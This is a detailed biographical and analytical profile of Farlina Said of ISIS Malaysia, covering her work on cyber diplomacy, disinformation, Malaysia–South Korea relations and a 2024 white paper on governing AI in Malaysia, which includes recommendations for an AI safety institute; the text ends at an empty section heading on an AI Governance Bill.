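# Farlina Said: career and work on cyber, technology and AI policy at ISIS Malaysia

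## Education, career and present role

Farlina Said is a Malaysian policy analyst who directs the Cyber and Technology Policy programme at the Institute of Strategic and International Studies (ISIS) Malaysia, a think tank in Kuala Lumpur. She joined the institute in 2015 as a foreign policy and security analyst. She has since worked on the rules states should follow in cyberspace, radicalisation, Malaysia's relations with South Korea and, more recently, artificial intelligence. She worked on a 2024 white paper about how Malaysia should govern AI, and in June 2026 she published an essay on the country's AI strategy and dependence on foreign technology.

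Farlina Said leads ISIS Malaysia's work on cybersecurity, technology policy and digital governance, according to a speaker's biography from Monash University Malaysia. The programme's researchers include Samantha Khoo, who specialises in AI governance and digital policy in Southeast Asia, according to her author's note on Stratsea, a regional analysis site.

Much of the work is public comment. ISIS Malaysia (2025) lists the programme's 2025 output, which includes a February article on an AI safety network for the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and an August news report that quotes Farlina, as Malaysian reporters call her, on the region's patchwork of cybercrime laws. In VietnamPlus' *Experts call for Malaysia's stronger online risk governance*, she credits Malaysia with steps towards better digital governance and says safer online spaces will need continued engagement because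 people are adopting new technology so quickly.

### The institute and Track II diplomacy

ISIS Malaysia was founded on 8 April 1983. Its mandate, as stated at the front of Zaikariah's research note *Extracting green premium from data centres* (2026), is to advance Malaysia's strategic interests, and it calls itself an autonomous research organisation. Its analysts therefore do not speak for the government. When Farlina argues that Malaysia should pass a law or set up a body, she is giving advice that ministries are free to ignore.

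The same research note lists five fields of work: foreign and security policy; trade and the economy; social policy and nation-building; technology and cyber; and energy and climate. The pairing of technology with cyber seems fairly recent. An apparently older description by ISIS Malaysia of its own work grouped technology with innovation, the environment and sustainable development, and did not mention cyber. Farlina's early work on cybersecurity was part of the institute's foreign policy and security work.

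Besides research, the institute conducts Track II diplomacy, in which scholars and other non-officials from different countries discuss policy. Track I diplomacy is between governments. In Track 1.5 talks, officials join the non-officials, usually in a private capacity.

Such talks are useful because a scholar can suggest a compromise and learn why it would fail in Hanoi or Seoul without committing anyone. When a foreign ministry official suggests one, the other side treats it as partly an offer. Ideas that survive the discussion can then go to ministries as a paper or a recommendation. Think tanks suit the role because their staff know the officials and can meet foreign counterparts year after year, while diplomats move to other postings. The drawback is that nothing they agree on binds a government.

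ISIS Malaysia does much of its Track II work through standing networks such as ASEAN-ISIS, a group formed in 1988 with one institute from each of ten Southeast Asian countries. ISIS Malaysia describes the group as having "a close relationship with ASEAN governments". For example, Vietnam's member, the Diplomatic Academy, belongs to the country's foreign ministry, so "non-official" is partly a matter of degree. These ties help the network's ideas reach governments, but they probably also discourage members from pressing points that would embarrass their own.

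The institute's executive chairman, Mohd Faiz Abdullah, leads its work in ASEAN-ISIS and the Pacific Economic Cooperation Council, according to ISIS Malaysia's *CERT FOUNDING TEAM*. He also co-chairs the Council for Security Cooperation in the Asia Pacific (CSCAP), where Farlina chaired a study group on international law in cyberspace from 2018 to 2021. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Farlina Said* lists the group as Track II, while Singapore International Cyber Week's *Ms Farlina Said*, written for the Singapore government-run conference, lists it as Track 1.5.

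### Training and posts

Farlina holds an MSc in Strategic Studies, with a certificate in terrorism studies, from the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies, a graduate school of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. Strategic studies deals with how states use force and the threat of it, which helps explain why she came to write about AI regulation through security and foreign policy.

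Her first post was in the institute's Foreign Policy and Security Studies programme. ISIS Malaysia's *Bureau of Foreign Policy and Security Studies* (2009) commits the unit to producing research as a basis for policy recommendations, providing opportunities for exchange and dialogue, and pursuing "track two" diplomacy with partners inside and outside the region. Bringing people together was therefore part of her job from the start, and nearly every biography of her mentions the dialogues and forums she has helped design.

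Farlina Said also wrote about cyber policy early on, publishing *Bolstering Defence in Cyberspace* in the New Straits Times, a Malaysian daily, on 2 February 2016. Nearly five years later, she was still an analyst in the same programme when she published an article on what she called Malaysia's "info-demic", the spread of false information. According to the summary in Stratsea's *Farlina Said*, she argued that quirks in the country's legislation and fact-checking make the solutions "decisively local".

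She must have become a senior analyst at ISIS Malaysia between December 2020 and November 2021. ISIS Malaysia's *60 years and beyond* (2020), the speakers' list for an event that December, gives her title as analyst. The first dated use of "senior analyst" is in a conference programme from ISIS Malaysia (2021), which gives the arrangements as of 22 November 2021. These documents contradict Singapore International Cyber Week, which calls her a senior analyst at the institute "since 2015" and, read literally, would make her senior from her first day. The change of title looks like a real promotion, since her colleague Harris Zainul made the same step between the same two events.

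Her move to the Cyber and Technology Policy programme is harder to date. Fulcrum's *Farlina Said*, a contributor's note on a Singapore website, calls her a fellow in the programme, and the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada calls her "fellow and team lead". Neither biography is dated. The Canadian one mentions conversations on AI governance that she held with support from Microsoft and MyDIGITAL, the Malaysian government's digital economy office. The radio station BFM 89.9 still introduced her as a senior analyst on 27 November 2024, in *Malaysia And South Korea Mark 64 Years Of Friendship* (2024). If that title was current, she was a fellow for less than a year, because she was director by October 2025. But broadcasters sometimes use old biographies, so she may have become a fellow earlier.

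The earliest securely dated use of "director" as her title is in a story of 22 October 2025 for the Malaysian news agency Bernama, Rashid's *Digital Policy Alignment Crucial To Unlock Next Phase Of ASEAN-S. Korea Growth* (2025). ISIS Malaysia reposted it on a website for Malaysia's year as ASEAN chair and labelled her "Director (CTP)", using her programme's initials. The repost is dated 22 August, which must be a mistake, because the story refers to an ASEAN summit "next week" that opened on 26 October. She may have been appointed somewhat before the story appeared.

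A more recent publication seems to contradict this. Nachiappan's *AI Governance in the Indo-Pacific* (2026), which contains her 2026 essay, was published in Singapore in June 2026. Its note on authors lists her as a senior analyst in Foreign Policy and Security Studies, but a few lines later it describes her as "formerly an analyst" in that programme who now supports some of its activities. The two descriptions cannot both be current. Apart from its first sentence, the note matches almost word for word the biography that ISIS Malaysia publishes of her. Unlocking Capital for Sustainability's *Farlina Said*, a speaker's profile, prints the same biography under the title of director. Most likely somebody joined the opening line of an old biography to the body of a newer one. The institute's own label and the Bernama story both identified her as director eight months before the volume came out,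 which confirms that she is the director.

### Radicalisation

Farlina's main subjects as an analyst included cybersecurity, Korea and radicalisation, the process by which people come to support or commit political violence. In 2018 and 2019 she sat on the Experts on Violent Extremism and Community Engagement (EVOKE) Council of the Southeast Asia Regional Centre for Counter-Terrorism (SEARCCT), a Malaysian government body that does research and training on terrorism and its prevention.

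As the council's name implies, it focused more on prevention among communities than on policing. The articles that SEARCCT (2020) commissioned in November 2019, around the end of Farlina's term, show the centre's wider interests. One covers Islamist violence in Malaysia before the American-led "war on terror". Another applies the Islamic idea of mercy for all creation to counter-terrorism, and a third deals with state paternalism and the resilience of communities. The collection carries a disclaimer that the opinions are the authors' own and not the Malaysian government's. ISIS Malaysia records Farlina's membership of the council and its dates, but no particular task. According to her current biography, she still supports the institute's work on radicalisation.

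### Malaysia and South Korea

Her work on Korea is better documented. It centres on the Malaysia Scholars on Korea (MASK) Network, which links Malaysian academics, policymakers and think-tank staff who follow relations with South Korea. In *Welcoming Remarks* (2020), Herizal Hazri, then the institute's chief executive, traced the network to a memorandum that ISIS Malaysia and the South Korean embassy signed in 2016. The network started in December 2017, and by the end of 2020 it had 19 members and was admitting six more. It held its own events and briefed visiting Korean delegations. Hazri thanked the embassy and said the work would not have happened without its support. This is Track II diplomacy backed by a government, which may have made the network's discussions less critical of Seoul.

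Farlina spoke at the network's event on 10 December 2020, which marked sixty years of diplomatic relations. The November 2021 conference programme lists her as a member of MASK and as co-moderator, with Nurliana Kamaruddin of Universiti Malaya, of a session on South Korea's New Southern Policy, President Moon Jae-in's drive for closer ties with Southeast Asia and India. The session covered whether Malaysia or ASEAN could contribute to peace on the Korean Peninsula and how to keep the policy going, a pressing question because Moon's single term would end the following May.

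In 2019, after joining ISIS Malaysia, Farlina took part in the Emerging Leaders Fellowship of the Institute for Unification Education, which belongs to South Korea's Ministry of Unification. The ministry handles relations with North Korea and plans for eventual reunification, and the institute teaches Koreans and foreigners about both. Hoo Chiew-Ping, a Malaysian specialist on Korea and a fellow member of MASK, held the same fellowship a year earlier.

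Hazri mentioned in 2020 that MASK's members had talked a year earlier about raising Malaysia's relationship with South Korea to a strategic partnership. The two governments did so in November 2024, during a three-day visit to South Korea by Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim. Farlina went on BFM 89.9's morning programme the day after the upgrade to discuss what would follow. Nothing shows that the scholars' talks led to the partnership, and Anwar was also seeking Korean investment on the trip.

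By 2025 her two fields had begun to merge. In the Bernama story she told Rashid that ASEAN and South Korea "may not differ greatly in principles" on digital policy, but that they needed to work on the nuances of practice and definition. She gave the example of South Korea's AI Act, which defines a category of "high-impact AI" that ASEAN could use as a reference point while it develops its own frameworks. A shared definition would let regulators in different countries know that they were talking about the same systems, without obliging any of them to copy Korean law. She also wanted the two sides to share information about online scams and attacks on critical infrastructure, and to set up operational contacts for use in a crisis. She suggested joint training programmes for the smaller ASEAN economies, which might otherwise struggle to join regional supply chains.

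## Cyber diplomacy and regional forums

Farlina Said's 2016 article on cyber defence focused on when a country may legally strike back after a cyberattack. Article 2(4) of the 1945 United Nations Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against each other, and Article 51 preserves their right to defend themselves against an armed attack. At the time, governments had not agreed whether malware that stops a power station counts as an armed attack, or how long afterwards the victim may still respond.

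Farlina Said began her discussion with the theft of US government personnel files, which came to light in 2015 and affected an estimated 22 million federal workers. China was suspected but denied responsibility. She considered the theft a low-aggression act, yet President Barack Obama had raised the possibility of sanctions, and a White House policy that December included military force among the possible responses to cyber operations. She hoped that a group of UN experts due to meet later in 2016 would clarify Article 51 of the UN Charter.

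That would have helped less than she implied. Copying files is espionage, which falls short of an armed attack on almost any reading, and a government can impose sanctions without a right of self-defence. A clearer Article 51 would matter for the much rarer operations that destroy something or kill someone.

Her other two hopes for 2016 were that war games would give the simulated enemy a serious strategic aim and that developed countries would share technology and knowledge with developing ones. War games without such an aim test whether systems stay up but teach officials little about the law or the limits of cyberwarfare. She wrote that Malaysia mostly treated cybersecurity as managing information and preventing leaks, and she doubted that assessments based on known threats would be enough.

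The UN experts failed to agree on a report. The study group that Farlina later helped chair blamed this largely on the experts' attempt to be specific about international law.

### The CSCAP study group

Eleven research institutes founded the Council for Security Cooperation in the Asia Pacific (CSCAP) in Kuala Lumpur in 1993, according to the Japan Institute of International Affairs' page on the council. Its members now include institutes from China, Russia, the United States and both Koreas. CSCAP's *Study Groups* page explains that the groups usually meet twice a year and finish by writing a memorandum of practical recommendations. If the steering committee approves the memorandum, CSCAP sends it to governments, especially through the ASEAN Regional Forum, where foreign ministry and defence officials from across the Asia-Pacific discuss security.

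This group took up the question of how international law applies in cyberspace. UN experts from 15 countries had agreed in 2013 that it does apply, which Diplo's *OEWG and Cybersecurity Negotiations* (2025) describes as a breakthrough, but they left open how. One open question is whether sovereignty is a rule or only a principle. If it is a rule, a state that breaks into another's government network may violate international law by the intrusion alone. If it is only a principle, the intrusion is unlawful only when it breaks another rule, such as the ban on force.

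The study group first met in Singapore on 26 and 27 February 2019, with just over 20 participants. RSIS's *CSCAP Study Group Meeting on International Law and Cyberspace* (2019), from the school where Farlina took her degree, names the keynote speaker as William Boothby, a retired air commodore. He had helped draft the Tallinn Manual, in which legal scholars set out how they think existing law applies to cyber operations. Malaysia's committee was to host the second meeting before the end of 2019. The third and fourth meetings were held online in December 2020 and June 2021, and only the co-chairing countries attended the fourth, according to JIIA's *CSCAP Latest Information*.

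Farlina Said's biographies differ on her role in the group. ISIS Malaysia's biography lists her as its chair, while the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's lists her as chair of its "Malaysian-leg". According to RSIS's report, the Singaporean, Malaysian and Japanese committees shared the chair, so she was most likely the Malaysian co-chair. The biographies also differ on whether CSCAP is Track 1.5 or Track 2, but CSCAP calls itself a "Track 2 forum" in the group's memorandum. The "Track 1.5" label probably reflects the presence of officials, who, according to Victoria University of Wellington's *The Council for Security Cooperation in the Asia-Pacific*, take part in their private capacities.

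The choice of co-chairs was deliberate. Japan, Malaysia and Singapore also co-chaired the ASEAN Regional Forum's official talks on the security of information technology, so the group's conclusions could easily reach officials who could use them.

Those conclusions appeared in September 2022 as CSCAP's *Memorandum No. 34*. The group found that domestic law can deal with many cyber incidents because breaking into a computer is already a crime in most countries. States have no binding agreement on international law for cyber operations, and most CSCAP member states had not published a position on the disputed concepts. The group could not say whether data counts as an object in law. If it does, wiping a database would resemble destroying property.

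The group was bolder about the threshold that Farlina had written about in 2016. It recommended judging a use of force by its scale and effects, taking into account its severity, the intended effect, who attacked whom, and the context. It gave deaths and damaged objects as physical examples, and significant economic loss, a widespread power cut, an attack on critical infrastructure and the removal of data as non-physical ones. The last example is surprisingly broad, because read literally it could include the kind of theft that Farlina had called low in aggression.

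The group also advised governments to begin with critical infrastructure, including shared systems such as undersea cables and the ASEAN Power Grid. It recommended the term "breach" instead of "cyber attack", citing flexibility. "Breach" also avoids implying that the victim has suffered an armed attack and may retaliate.

Even non-officials disagreed on vocabulary. Russia's committee asked in footnotes to replace "cybersecurity" with "security in the use of ICTs" (information and communications technologies) and "cyberspace" with "information space". Moscow has long preferred terms built on "information", which can cover what people say online as well as the networks that carry it.

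### Cyber norms, workshops and conferences

Because states could not agree on law, much of their diplomacy focused on cyber norms, which are mostly non-binding expectations of how states should behave. UN experts listed eleven in 2015, including that a state should not intentionally damage another's critical infrastructure through cyber operations. If a government shut down a neighbour's hospital network in peacetime, other governments could cite the norm as an agreed standard when they condemned it, but the neighbour could not use it to take the case to court or demand a penalty.

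ASEAN has endorsed the eleven norms, and in October 2024 it released a checklist for implementing them, championed by Malaysia and Singapore. *ASEAN cyber norms need broad stakeholder engagement* (2025), a commentary from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) in *The Strategist*, suggests that adoption may never have been the hard part. It argues that Southeast Asian militaries and intelligence agencies are reluctant to discuss what they do because they are acquiring cyber tools and see the norms as constraints.

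Farlina was a facilitator for "Cyber Norms for Responsible State Behaviour", part of an ASPI project to build expertise in the region. In 2025, ASPI's Gatra Priyandita interviewed her and Louise Marie Hurel of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, for ASPI's *Status update* on how states had interpreted the norms ten years on.

Said was also the Malaysia expert for Cyber ASEAN, a project that the Pacific Forum, a think tank in Honolulu, ran with Australian government support. On 5 September 2023 she co-chaired all four plenary sessions of its closed-door meeting in Kuala Lumpur. Pacific Forum's *Cyber ASEAN conducts final country consultation in Malaysia* lists the National Cyber Security Agency, the foreign ministry, the armed forces and Microsoft among those present. Company representatives said that most Malaysian firms "adopt then customize" foreign security standards.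 Large multinationals can afford certification under ISO 27001, an international standard, while smaller firms tend to use a free American framework as a guide. The representatives also wanted stronger incentives to share information with the government.

She was a moderator at Singapore International Cyber Week. A tentative November 2025 agenda from the Centre for International Law (2025) at the National University of Singapore also lists her as moderator of a session on maritime cyber threats.

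Her part in three other forums is less clear. Her biography for Singapore International Cyber Week states that her "research and ideas have reached" East Asia Summit workshops, an open forum at the Internet Governance Forum, and events held alongside the UN Open-Ended Working Group, in which all UN members could discuss state conduct in cyberspace. She may have spoken at these events, or somebody else may have presented her work. *UN Cyber OEWG Ends after Five-Year Run* (Samuel, 2025) reported that the working group finished in July 2025 by recommending a permanent "Global Mechanism" for the talks.

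### False information

In 2020 Farlina turned to a domestic problem, the false claims that spread in Malaysia with COVID-19. *The COVID-19 Infodemic in Malaysia* (Harris Zainul and Farlina Said, August 2020) examined the fact-checks on Sebenarnya.my, a site run under the communications regulator. Harris sorted about 350 of them by type of claim, medium and apparent motive. In 91% of cases he judged that the person behind the claim either wanted to provoke people, with no visible political aim, or sincerely believed it.

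That category groups trolls with honest people. This would normally be a flaw in the coding, but the paper uses it to argue that if a researcher cannot tell a malicious post from a mistaken one, a law against content intended to "annoy" will expose honest people to investigation. By 12 July 2020, the police had opened 266 investigations into false information about COVID-19, and 17 people had been found guilty.

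The two proposed a narrower law, limited to COVID-19, that would punish people only if they spread falsehoods intentionally and their claims caused, or were likely to cause, a specified harm. This would protect people who were honestly mistaken. But prosecutors would have to prove intent, which the paper's data suggest is hard, and convictions might be rare. The paper itself cites research that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment.

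By the end of the year, Malaysian politicians were discussing whether to revive the repealed Anti-Fake News Act. In Stratsea's *Info-demic in Malaysia* (2020), Farlina replied that the authorities already had laws they could use, and that more punishment would not address the main difficulty, trust. Sebenarnya.my checks a rumour by asking the official body concerned. If the rumour is that a product is not halal, the site shows the official certificate, which won't persuade anyone who already distrusts the certifying body.

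She also blamed "cyber troopers", the paid or loyal supporters whom parties on both sides use to make opinions look more popular than they are. Fact-checking does little against them, because each post may be true or a matter of opinion, and the deception may lie in the number of voices. She proposed more open discussion of political manipulation and a public taste for debating issues, but said little about how to bring either about.

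### Cybersecurity and trade in ASEAN

Her later writing treats cybersecurity as a condition for trade. *Advancing ASEAN's Digital Economy* (Farlina Said and Farah Nabilah, July 2024) discussed the Digital Economy Framework Agreement, a binding pact that ASEAN was negotiating. Its backers expected it to help the region's digital economy reach US$2 trillion by 2030. The agreement would mostly bring rules on matters such as data flows and online safety closer together, whereas an ordinary trade deal cuts tariffs.

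Said and Nabilah found obstacles in some countries' requirements that companies keep data within their borders, and in Brunei's draft privacy law, which did not make clear whether it would require this for cloud computing. They also found a head start in Cambodia, whose draft cybersecurity law resembled the one Malaysia had just passed.

Their first recommendation was to raise minimum standards and to cover recovery as well as protection. They argued that ASEAN's existing standards encourage companies to buy defences without planning for what to do if those defences fail. They pointed to disruptions in 2023 at data centres used by DBS and Citibank, which affected 2.5 million payments although both banks had recovery plans. They also cited an IBM estimate that basic measures such as software updates could have mitigated 85% of attacks on critical sectors. The bank case is stronger support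 for their point about recovery, since the IBM estimate mainly supports better protection.

The second recommendation was that ASEAN countries broaden the definitions in their intellectual property laws for AI. Copyright law typically treats computer code as a literary work, and an algorithm may qualify for a patent only if it solves a practical problem. The authors also suggested oversight of the data used to train AI models, or a licensing system to stop developers from using people's work without credit.

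### Can ASEAN align its laws?

By August 2025, the news coverage in which Farlina appeared included many calls for countries to align their laws. David Martinez Vinluan, who heads the secretariat of ASEAN's police chiefs, warned that criminals could exploit differences between national laws (Free Malaysia Today, 2025). Subash Rengasamy, a lawyer at Interpol, said that inconsistent rules on evidence and on how long companies must keep data were stalling investigations.

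Farlina's comments in that story were milder. She said that 5G networks, connected devices and operational technology, the systems that run industrial machinery, all needed specific protections and staff with up-to-date skills. She also said that ASEAN was drafting a new cybersecurity strategy and that its members usually do fairly well in the International Telecommunication Union's cybersecurity index. In 2024, five of ASEAN's ten members at the time were in the index's top tier.

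She had been more specific on 1 August, in Xinhua's *Stronger cybersecurity key to unlocking ASEAN's digital potential, experts say* (2025), which already gave her title as director. Harmonisation "goes beyond cybercrime laws", she said. She said governments also needed laws that let them share information, and had to decide what was worth sharing and which clearing house would handle it. She urged ASEAN to be "realistic" and focus on a few goals. In October, discussing South Korea, she told Rashid that growing movement of people, business and data would lay the foundation for harmonisation. The trade agreement is based more on the hope that common rules will increase that movement.

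Full alignment looks unlikely. ASEAN decides by consensus, so any of its eleven members can delay or weaken a text. Members also start from very different positions. *Strengthening ASEAN Cybersecurity*, a brief from the regional economic research institute ERIA, found that they lack common definitions of terms as basic as "crisis" and "widespread disruption" (Mahusin and Prilliadi, 2024). Some have criteria for when an incident is serious enough to trigger a national response, but several have none. Even the more digitally advanced countries are short of skilled staff. In June 2026 the Stimson Center (2026), an American think tank, still described the region's legal frameworks as lagging and its capacities as uneven.

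Smaller steps are more plausible. Interpol encourages countries to align their laws with the Budapest Convention on cybercrime and the newer UN convention, according to Subash, and each country can do that without waiting for an ASEAN decision. The ASEAN Regional Forum already has a directory of contacts for cyber incidents, which Malaysia and Australia worked to establish. A shared scale for rating incidents would be a modest addition, and it would give officials in Vientiane and Singapore the same definition of a serious attack. The strategy Farlina mentioned has since come out as the *ASEAN Cybersecurity Cooperation Strategy 2026-2030*, which ASEAN (2026) dates to April 2026.

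Information sharing, her priority, may be difficult to achieve. Selvakumar Manickam, who directs a cybersecurity research centre at Universiti Sains Malaysia, told the same forum that even within one country, national agencies keep their data to themselves and work separately. A regional clearing house would depend on each government first getting its own agencies to contribute.

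## The 2024 white paper on governing AI in Malaysia

Farlina Said wrote the white paper *Future of Malaysia's AI governance* (Said and Nabilah, 2024) with Farah Nabilah, an analyst at ISIS Malaysia. It advised the government to put one body in charge of AI policy and to work out which risks were most serious before writing a new law. It also suggested two research centres, one for data and one for AI safety.

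The paper's most debatable advice is about when to move from soft law (guidelines, codes and standards that people follow voluntarily) to hard law (binding legislation with penalties). When the paper came out in November 2024, Malaysia had no general AI law. The science ministry had issued national guidelines on AI governance and ethics that September, but the Malaysian law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners (2026) describes them as non-binding.

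### The workshop

The paper grew out of a workshop on 27 June 2024, which MyDIGITAL and ISIS Malaysia organised with support from Microsoft. The paper gives the number of participants as 39, but its attendance list has 38 names. About half of the people listed worked for ministries, regulators or other public bodies, including the central bank and the Attorney-General's Chambers. Six worked for companies, two each from Microsoft, the payments network PayNet and the AI firm WISE AI. Most of the others were academics or think-tank researchers.

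The participants split into groups on institutions, law and the wider "ecosystem" of skills, data and infrastructure. They listed ideals, challenges and solutions, and voted on most of the lists.

| Item | List | Votes | All votes on that list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmes on AI awareness, safety and training | Ecosystem solutions | 9 | 27 |
| AI safety fitted to local conditions | Ecosystem challenges | 7 | 25 |
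| Data governance and ethics centre | Institutional solutions | 7 | 9 |
| Standardised transparency instead of trade secrets | Legal solutions | 6 | 17 |
| Accountability for AI decisions | Legal challenges | 6 | 15 |
| New hard law | Legal ideals | 0 | 3 |

New hard law got no votes, but this is weak evidence that participants rejected it. The eight legal ideals drew only three votes in all, and five got none. One of those five was adapting Malaysia's seven AI principles to the country, even though a very similar concern topped the ecosystem challenges with seven votes.

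Said and Nabilah nevertheless reported, as the workshop's first finding, that a new legal framework was "not the primary concern of participants". This is partly fair, since training and data drew far more votes. But three votes went to a minimal legislative framework supported by standards, and it is hard to hold anyone accountable for an AI decision unless somebody can impose a penalty.

With so few voters, two or three people could have changed the order of most lists. The white paper does not state how many votes each person had. The exercise is useful mainly as a record of what worried a well-placed group of officials and specialists in mid-2024. It offers no direct support for an AI safety institute, which was not on any of the lists.

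### Which AI to govern, and how soon

The white paper proposed a threshold so that regulators would not waste effort on ordinary software. Governance would begin with AI that can infer from data, affects the physical or virtual world, and can train other systems. These criteria came from definitions used in the European Union, Britain and Japan. The paper's examples were a chatbot that deduces personal details while helping customers and an AI system that manages processes in critical infrastructure.

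The third condition is a problem because a customer-service chatbot need not train anything, and neither does a hiring system like Amazon's, which the white paper cites for discriminating against women. Taken literally, the condition would exclude many of the concerns raised in the white paper, so the first two conditions would have worked better alone.

Said and Nabilah based their advice on timing partly on a 2024 study by the market research firm International Data Corporation, which graded countries on how ready their businesses, government and society were. The study classed Malaysia and Indonesia as "AI explorers", the lowest of four grades and two below Malaysia's goal of "AI innovator". Said and Nabilah concluded that Malaysia should first build up its market, data, talent and research, and might have to take "the long road" to laws on specific AI harms.

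This doesn't quite follow. A country's readiness to develop AI is a poor guide to how many of its people AI already affects. The white paper cites a survey by Microsoft and LinkedIn that put AI adoption in Malaysia at 84%, against 75% worldwide, and mentions that courts in Sabah and Sarawak had an AI system to assist with sentencing. A defendant needs the same protection whether the software was developed in Malaysia or abroad.

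Malaysia's own experience with cybersecurity is a better argument for going slowly. A 2008 policy organised the protection of critical infrastructure by sector. At first the government asked operators to do little more than join exercises meant to build trust, so that they would share information about incidents. The cabinet imposed obligations such as the ISO 27001 security standard in 2010, the National Security Council further defined operators' responsibilities in 2013, and the Cyber Security Act followed in 2024. Said and Nabilah concluded that regulators need companies' trust because they depend on companies for information, and that the government needs its own technical expertise, which it had built up in the agency CyberSecurity Malaysia.

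The white paper's other precedent, the Personal Data Protection Act 2010, was by contrast binding law from the start. The act set seven general principles, which sectors such as telecommunications turned into codes of practice. This gave Malaysia a model for passing a short binding law first and leaving the details to each sector. The white paper recognises that AI governance might take this form, and acknowledges that recent amendments to the act showed a need for more than self-assessment.

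### The four recommendations

The first recommendation was to create a single policymaking body. Fragmented communication was the institutional group's top challenge, with five votes, partly because the science ministry had written the AI roadmap and ethics guidelines but the Digital Ministry had the mandate to lead discussions on AI. The new body would take stock of existing policies, set adoption targets, determine the data that agencies needed to share and check whether training programmes worked. It might also run a flagship national project, such as building AI models locally.

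The central body would leave much of the oversight to existing regulators. Under sectoral governance, each regulator supervises AI in its own sector, because it already knows the companies and what can go wrong. The white paper gave the example of the Securities Commission, which had added AI principles to its technology-risk guidance for capital markets. It called for companies to give sector regulators standardised transparency reports and for independent assessors to check the systems. Sectoral governance works less well for a general chatbot that gives medical, legal and financial advice, so the central body would have to decide who was responsible.

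The white paper's second recommendation was to avoid rushing into binding laws and look first for gaps in existing legislation. A high-level task force would identify which misuses of AI were unacceptable and needed a law. The paper already identified several gaps. Road traffic law did not settle who was liable when a self-driving vehicle killed someone, and the paper described child protection laws as insufficient against deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings made with AI.

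The white paper also proposed that any legal framework for AI accountability cover the government, with "no carve-outs" like the government's exemption from the data protection act. This matters because some of the most damaging errors happen when officials automate decisions about people who cannot switch to another provider. In Australia, an automated debt-collection system introduced in 2015 wrongly flagged more than 381,000 people. The proposal received one vote at the workshop, so it reflects the authors' judgement more than the participants'.

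The third recommendation, a data governance and ethics centre, had much more support, with seven of the nine votes for institutional solutions. AI developers need data, and the Malaysian government holds a lot of it. But the white paper found that some was missing or hard to obtain, that sharing it raised privacy concerns, and that the Official Secrets Act 1972 might make civil servants cautious. The centre would study how to share data while preserving privacy. Because the centre could be expensive, the white paper offered a national data strategy as another option.

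Finally, Said and Nabilah proposed an AI safety institute to test AI systems, study their risks and advise the government. Britain had set up a stand-alone institute, while Singapore had given the job to a university centre. Malaysia's could begin with a sandbox, a controlled setting where developers test a system before wide release, and could build on a pilot the science ministry had already launched. It would also keep a harms repository, an ongoing record of harms caused by AI. They suggested drawing on the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's public database of AI risks, but wanted Malaysia to develop its own understanding because culture and national security affect which risks matter. The seven votes for locally adapted AI safety support that reasoning, though not necessarily the institute itself.

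### The case for waiting

An advocate of earlier legislation could start with the gaps identified in the white paper. If the law does not protect a child from deepfakes, every year of delay leaves more children without a remedy. Voluntary guidelines give a regulator no power to order a company to stop. Delay also makes it harder to learn what is going wrong, because companies have little reason to disclose their failures voluntarily. Without a legal duty to report, a harms repository would probably contain mostly cases already reported in newspapers.

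Thulasy Suppiah, a Malaysian technology lawyer, argued in The Star's *AI Bill to iron out usage* (2026) that clear rules let companies invest without fear of sudden bans or inconsistent enforcement. *Leading Regional AI Governance* (2025), from the civil society group Sinar Project, called Malaysia's ethical principles too broad and said they urgently needed "operational assurances".

Said and Nabilah were willing to strengthen existing laws on critical matters such as crime and discrimination, but were hesitant about new legislation, which they thought might be ineffective, create uncertainty and stifle competition. As evidence, they pointed to the European Union's data protection regulation. It had made people more aware of their rights, but research they cited found that it favoured large firms over small ones because of compliance costs and the public's greater trust in big companies.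 They also noted that the EU's AI Act followed about six years of assessing risks. They still expected Malaysia to need clear and comprehensive hard law eventually, partly so that businesses would know the boundaries.

This is a good reason not to copy the EU's act in a hurry, but a poor one for delaying a short law that requires companies to report serious incidents. The white paper did not propose such a law, which would cost small firms relatively little and would produce the evidence the paper calls for gathering first.

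Microsoft's involvement deserves some suspicion. The company supported the workshop and sent two participants, and its employee Adilah Junid was one of four people thanked in the paper for feedback and guidance. A Microsoft director gave opening remarks at a forum on AI governance that June, where Farlina moderated a panel (ISIS Malaysia, 2024). Microsoft was investing US$2.2 billion in Malaysia and had an obvious interest in how the country regulated AI.

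However, nothing shows that Microsoft shaped the advice, and some of it would be inconvenient for the company. Six votes went to standardised transparency "instead of trade secrets", and the white paper adopts the idea along with independent assessments. It also isn't clear that delay suits Microsoft best. If strict rules favour large firms, as the white paper argues, Microsoft could comply with them more easily than a Malaysian start-up could. The more practical concern is that the organisers chose the participants, few of whom obviously represented people harmed by AI.

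### What Malaysia has done since

The cabinet approved a coordinating body, the National AI Office (NAIO), on 28 August 2024, according to W.Media's *Malaysia’s National AI Office to be empowered on July 28* (2026). Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim inaugurated it on 12 December, according to MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Launches National AI Office (NAIO)* (2024). The white paper came out after the cabinet's decision, so it cannot have prompted it. The June workshop conceivably could have, since senior officials from the digital and science ministries attended and NAIO later operated under MyDIGITAL, but no source makes that connection.

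The Khazanah Research Institute, another Malaysian think tank, gave similar advice. *Navigating Malaysia's AI Future* (Tan, 2024) drew recommendations from a roundtable the institute held the day before the cabinet's decision. Jun-E Tan had also attended the ISIS Malaysia workshop. The institute's report, *AI Governance in Malaysia*, recommended better national coordination and an agile regulatory framework.

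In July 2026 a permanent company under the Digital Ministry, AI Malaysia Berhad, took over NAIO's functions. AI Malaysia says its responsibilities include a Malaysia AI Safety Institute. On 24 November the digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, told parliament that the institute, then still under development, would research and test safety risks and develop standards, as reported in Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026). This is close to what Said and Nabilah proposed. But AI Malaysia must also speed up AI adoption, according to MyDIGITAL's *Official launch of AI Malaysia* (2026), so the institute's testers may have to warn against systems that the company is promoting.

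The white paper also suggested that Malaysia could save resources by joining an international network on AI safety. ASEAN's leaders established one for the region, the ASEAN AI Safety Network (ASEAN AI Safe), in a declaration on 26 October 2025. Malaysia championed the network and planned to host its permanent secretariat, according to MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety*. It is unclear whether the secretariat was operating by late 2026. ISIS Malaysia's article on such a network appeared eight months before the declaration, but nothing shows that it influenced ASEAN's leaders.

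#### The AI Governance Bill

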